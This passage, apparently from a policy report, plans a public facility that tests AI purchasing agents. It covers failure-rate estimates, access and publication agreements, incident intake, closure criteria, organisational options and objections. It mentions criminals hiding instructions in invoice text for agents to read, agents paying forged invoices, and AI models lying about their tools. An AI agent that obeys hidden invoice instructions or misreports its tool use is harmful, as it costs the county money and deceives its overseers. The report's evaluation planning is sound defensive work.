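These calculations apply only to the mix of tasks in the test. To reweight the results for the county's real work, the facility must know how often each situation occurs in that work. Vehicle testers had recordings of ordinary traffic, but nobody has equivalent records for purchasing agents.

Suppose the agent pays 2% of forged invoices. It will make four such payments per million invoices if one invoice in 5,000 is forged, but only 0.4 if one in 50,000 is. The county can't tell from its fraud records which rate is right, because they include only discovered frauds and date from a time when people read the invoices. Criminals who know that an agent reads the invoices may hide instructions in the text, which would have been pointless against a clerk.

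The companies that run the models have the best records, but even those have large gaps. Anthropic can see the individual actions of its customers' agents but has no reliable way to link them into complete tasks. It also can't tell whether the financial trades its models order actually take place.

Public records are a weak replacement. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, the replays predicted the rates of undesirable behaviour to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest.

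Public bodies could collect the missing data themselves. If ten counties each made 20,000 purchases a year, a one-in-5,000 situation would come up about 40 times a year, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 30%. Until those data are available, the facility should report results by situation, such as "paid 2% of forged invoices", rather than a single failure rate for real use.

### 7. Agree on access and publication

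To test for dangerous abilities, the AI Security Institute wants access to versions of a model without the usual safeguards, and permission to train the model further. The county has simpler needs and should test the exact product it would buy, with the same instructions, tools and spending limits.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can see the secret tasks, so the institute wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests. If the developer instead installs the model at the facility, the tasks stay secret, but the facility has to protect a valuable model from theft. The CAISI+ proposal calls for a sealed computing centre able to resist foreign governments, and warns that CAISI+ could not safely hold the most advanced models without one. For invoice tasks, a contract that forbids logging is probably enough, as long as the facility regularly writes new tasks.

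Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warns that outside evaluators already have limited access to models and that tighter security will limit it further. Public bodies have an advantage because they are customers and can write testing access into their purchasing contracts.

The same contract should settle what the facility will publish. NIST plans a public leaderboard with each model's name, its scores and their uncertainty. A purchasing facility should add the number of attempts, the software version and the kinds of failure. It can withhold the text of secret tests, and delay publishing a newly discovered attack for, say, 90 days while the developer fixes the vulnerability.

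The US government's voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities are an example of testing whose rules were not settled in public. In August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official had not immediately explained how the government would report results or what it would measure. The administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some secrecy about hacking tests is reasonable, but outsiders could judge the system better if they knew who sees the results and what follows from a failure.

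The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they take no money from the developers. Adding an assessor would take time, but the county can easily separate the two roles by having the facility run the tests and publish the results while the county decides what to buy.

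Developers may ask to see their scores before agreeing to appear on the leaderboard. If the facility accepts this, developers who fail will opt out and the leaderboard will list only passes.

### 8. Add new incidents and set an end date

When an official blocks a strange payment, the facility should turn it into a scenario within weeks and run it on every agent that member bodies use. This requires records of what the agent saw, what it was allowed to do and when a person intervened. Scenarios can also come from banks' fraud warnings and developers' own reports of failures. Williams and colleagues recommend checking after each release whether the original list missed any important kind of misbehaviour. A useful measure for the county is the share of blocked payments that match no existing scenario, which should fall if the facility is learning from its members.

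The CAISI+ proposal would authorise the new centre for five years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review it after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific quality. Three years is a reasonable time to wait before judging an institution, but the facility should review its tests at least once a year because agents can become too capable for a test within months.

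The founders should also agree on when to close the facility. They might close it if fewer than five public bodies used a result in a purchasing decision during the past year, or if a private laboratory offered the same service for less. By contrast, NIST's plan for its testing programme has four phases, the last of which is continuous growth. The national laboratory proposal acknowledges complaints that older federally funded laboratories expanded beyond their original mission and that agencies renewed their contracts without properly considering alternatives. A facility that closes can publish its replicas and old secret tests, which would be more useful to others than the empty track left by a closed vehicle proving ground.

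### One facility, a network or free software

| Form | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single national facility | Can keep tests secret and compare rival products | Slow to set up, and one error affects every user |
| Network of test sites | Close to local records and specialist knowledge | Results may not be comparable |
| Free software that anyone can run | Cheap, quick and open to inspection | No secret tests, and users can hide bad results |

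A single facility can best protect secret tests and unreleased models, and it gives a small developer one place to go. But if its scoring program wrongly passes an agent that does nothing, every county that relies on it will make the same mistake.

A network could build on existing testbeds. The *AI R&D Testbed Inventory* from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, lists 40 federally funded testbeds relevant to AI. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is funding upgrades to several, including Mcity, where researchers will be able to test machine learning systems in complete driving situations. Such sites suit work that needs special equipment. For purchasing, the main benefit of a network would be the variety of its members' records, since a hospital and a school district deal with different suppliers and kinds of fraud.

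Comparing results across the network would require common rules. NIST reports that an international network of government testing bodies has published a list of key practices. Congress has considered a more formal arrangement in the TEST AI Act, whose 2025 version would have NIST run a pilot that uses testbeds to develop measurement standards (U.S. Senate, 2025). The Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) describes it as a collaboration with the Department of Energy to make AI used by federal agencies trustworthy. An earlier version passed a Senate committee but stalled before a floor vote, according to CDO Magazine (2025), so planners can't count on funding from the bill.

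Free software would reach the most users. A small town could download the replica bank and try an agent the same afternoon. But a company that runs the tests itself can repeat them until it likes the result. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment in one task out of 1,000 on average has a 5% chance of making none in a series of 2,995 runs. If the company runs ten such series, the chance that at least one has no unauthorised payments is 40%. Free tests also tend to come in incompatible formats, so testing an agent on five of them may require writing five separate connections.

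A combination looks best for purchasing agents: free software for the replicas and practice tasks, a small national team to keep the secret tests and publish the scores, and records and new incidents from the public bodies that use the agents. The national team could start with a handful of people inside an existing institution. If nobody uses its results, the public will have lost a few million dollars at most.

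### Objections

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of, and that results on one set of tasks support predictions only about similar tasks. Both points apply to the county. An agent could pass 11,100 runs and then fall for a fraud that nobody had invented when the staff wrote the tests. Supervising agents in use and learning from new incidents can reduce this problem but cannot remove it.

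A public score may also reassure people too much. NIST warns readers not to expect results on its small number of tasks to carry over to new ones, and says its reports are not endorsements. A busy purchasing officer may not read the warning. The report card should state the spending limits and the kind of supervision the tests assumed, so that nobody concludes that an agent that passed with human approval would also pass without it.

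The most practical objection is that the county could spend its money on better payment controls. Its bank could refuse to pay any account that isn't on an approved list, whatever the agent tries to do. This would be cheaper than 11,100 test runs, and the county should do it first. But the bank would still pay an approved supplier's invoice for the 40 tonnes of road salt, because it can't tell that nobody ordered the salt. The tests should include the controls the county will use and focus on payments those controls would allow.
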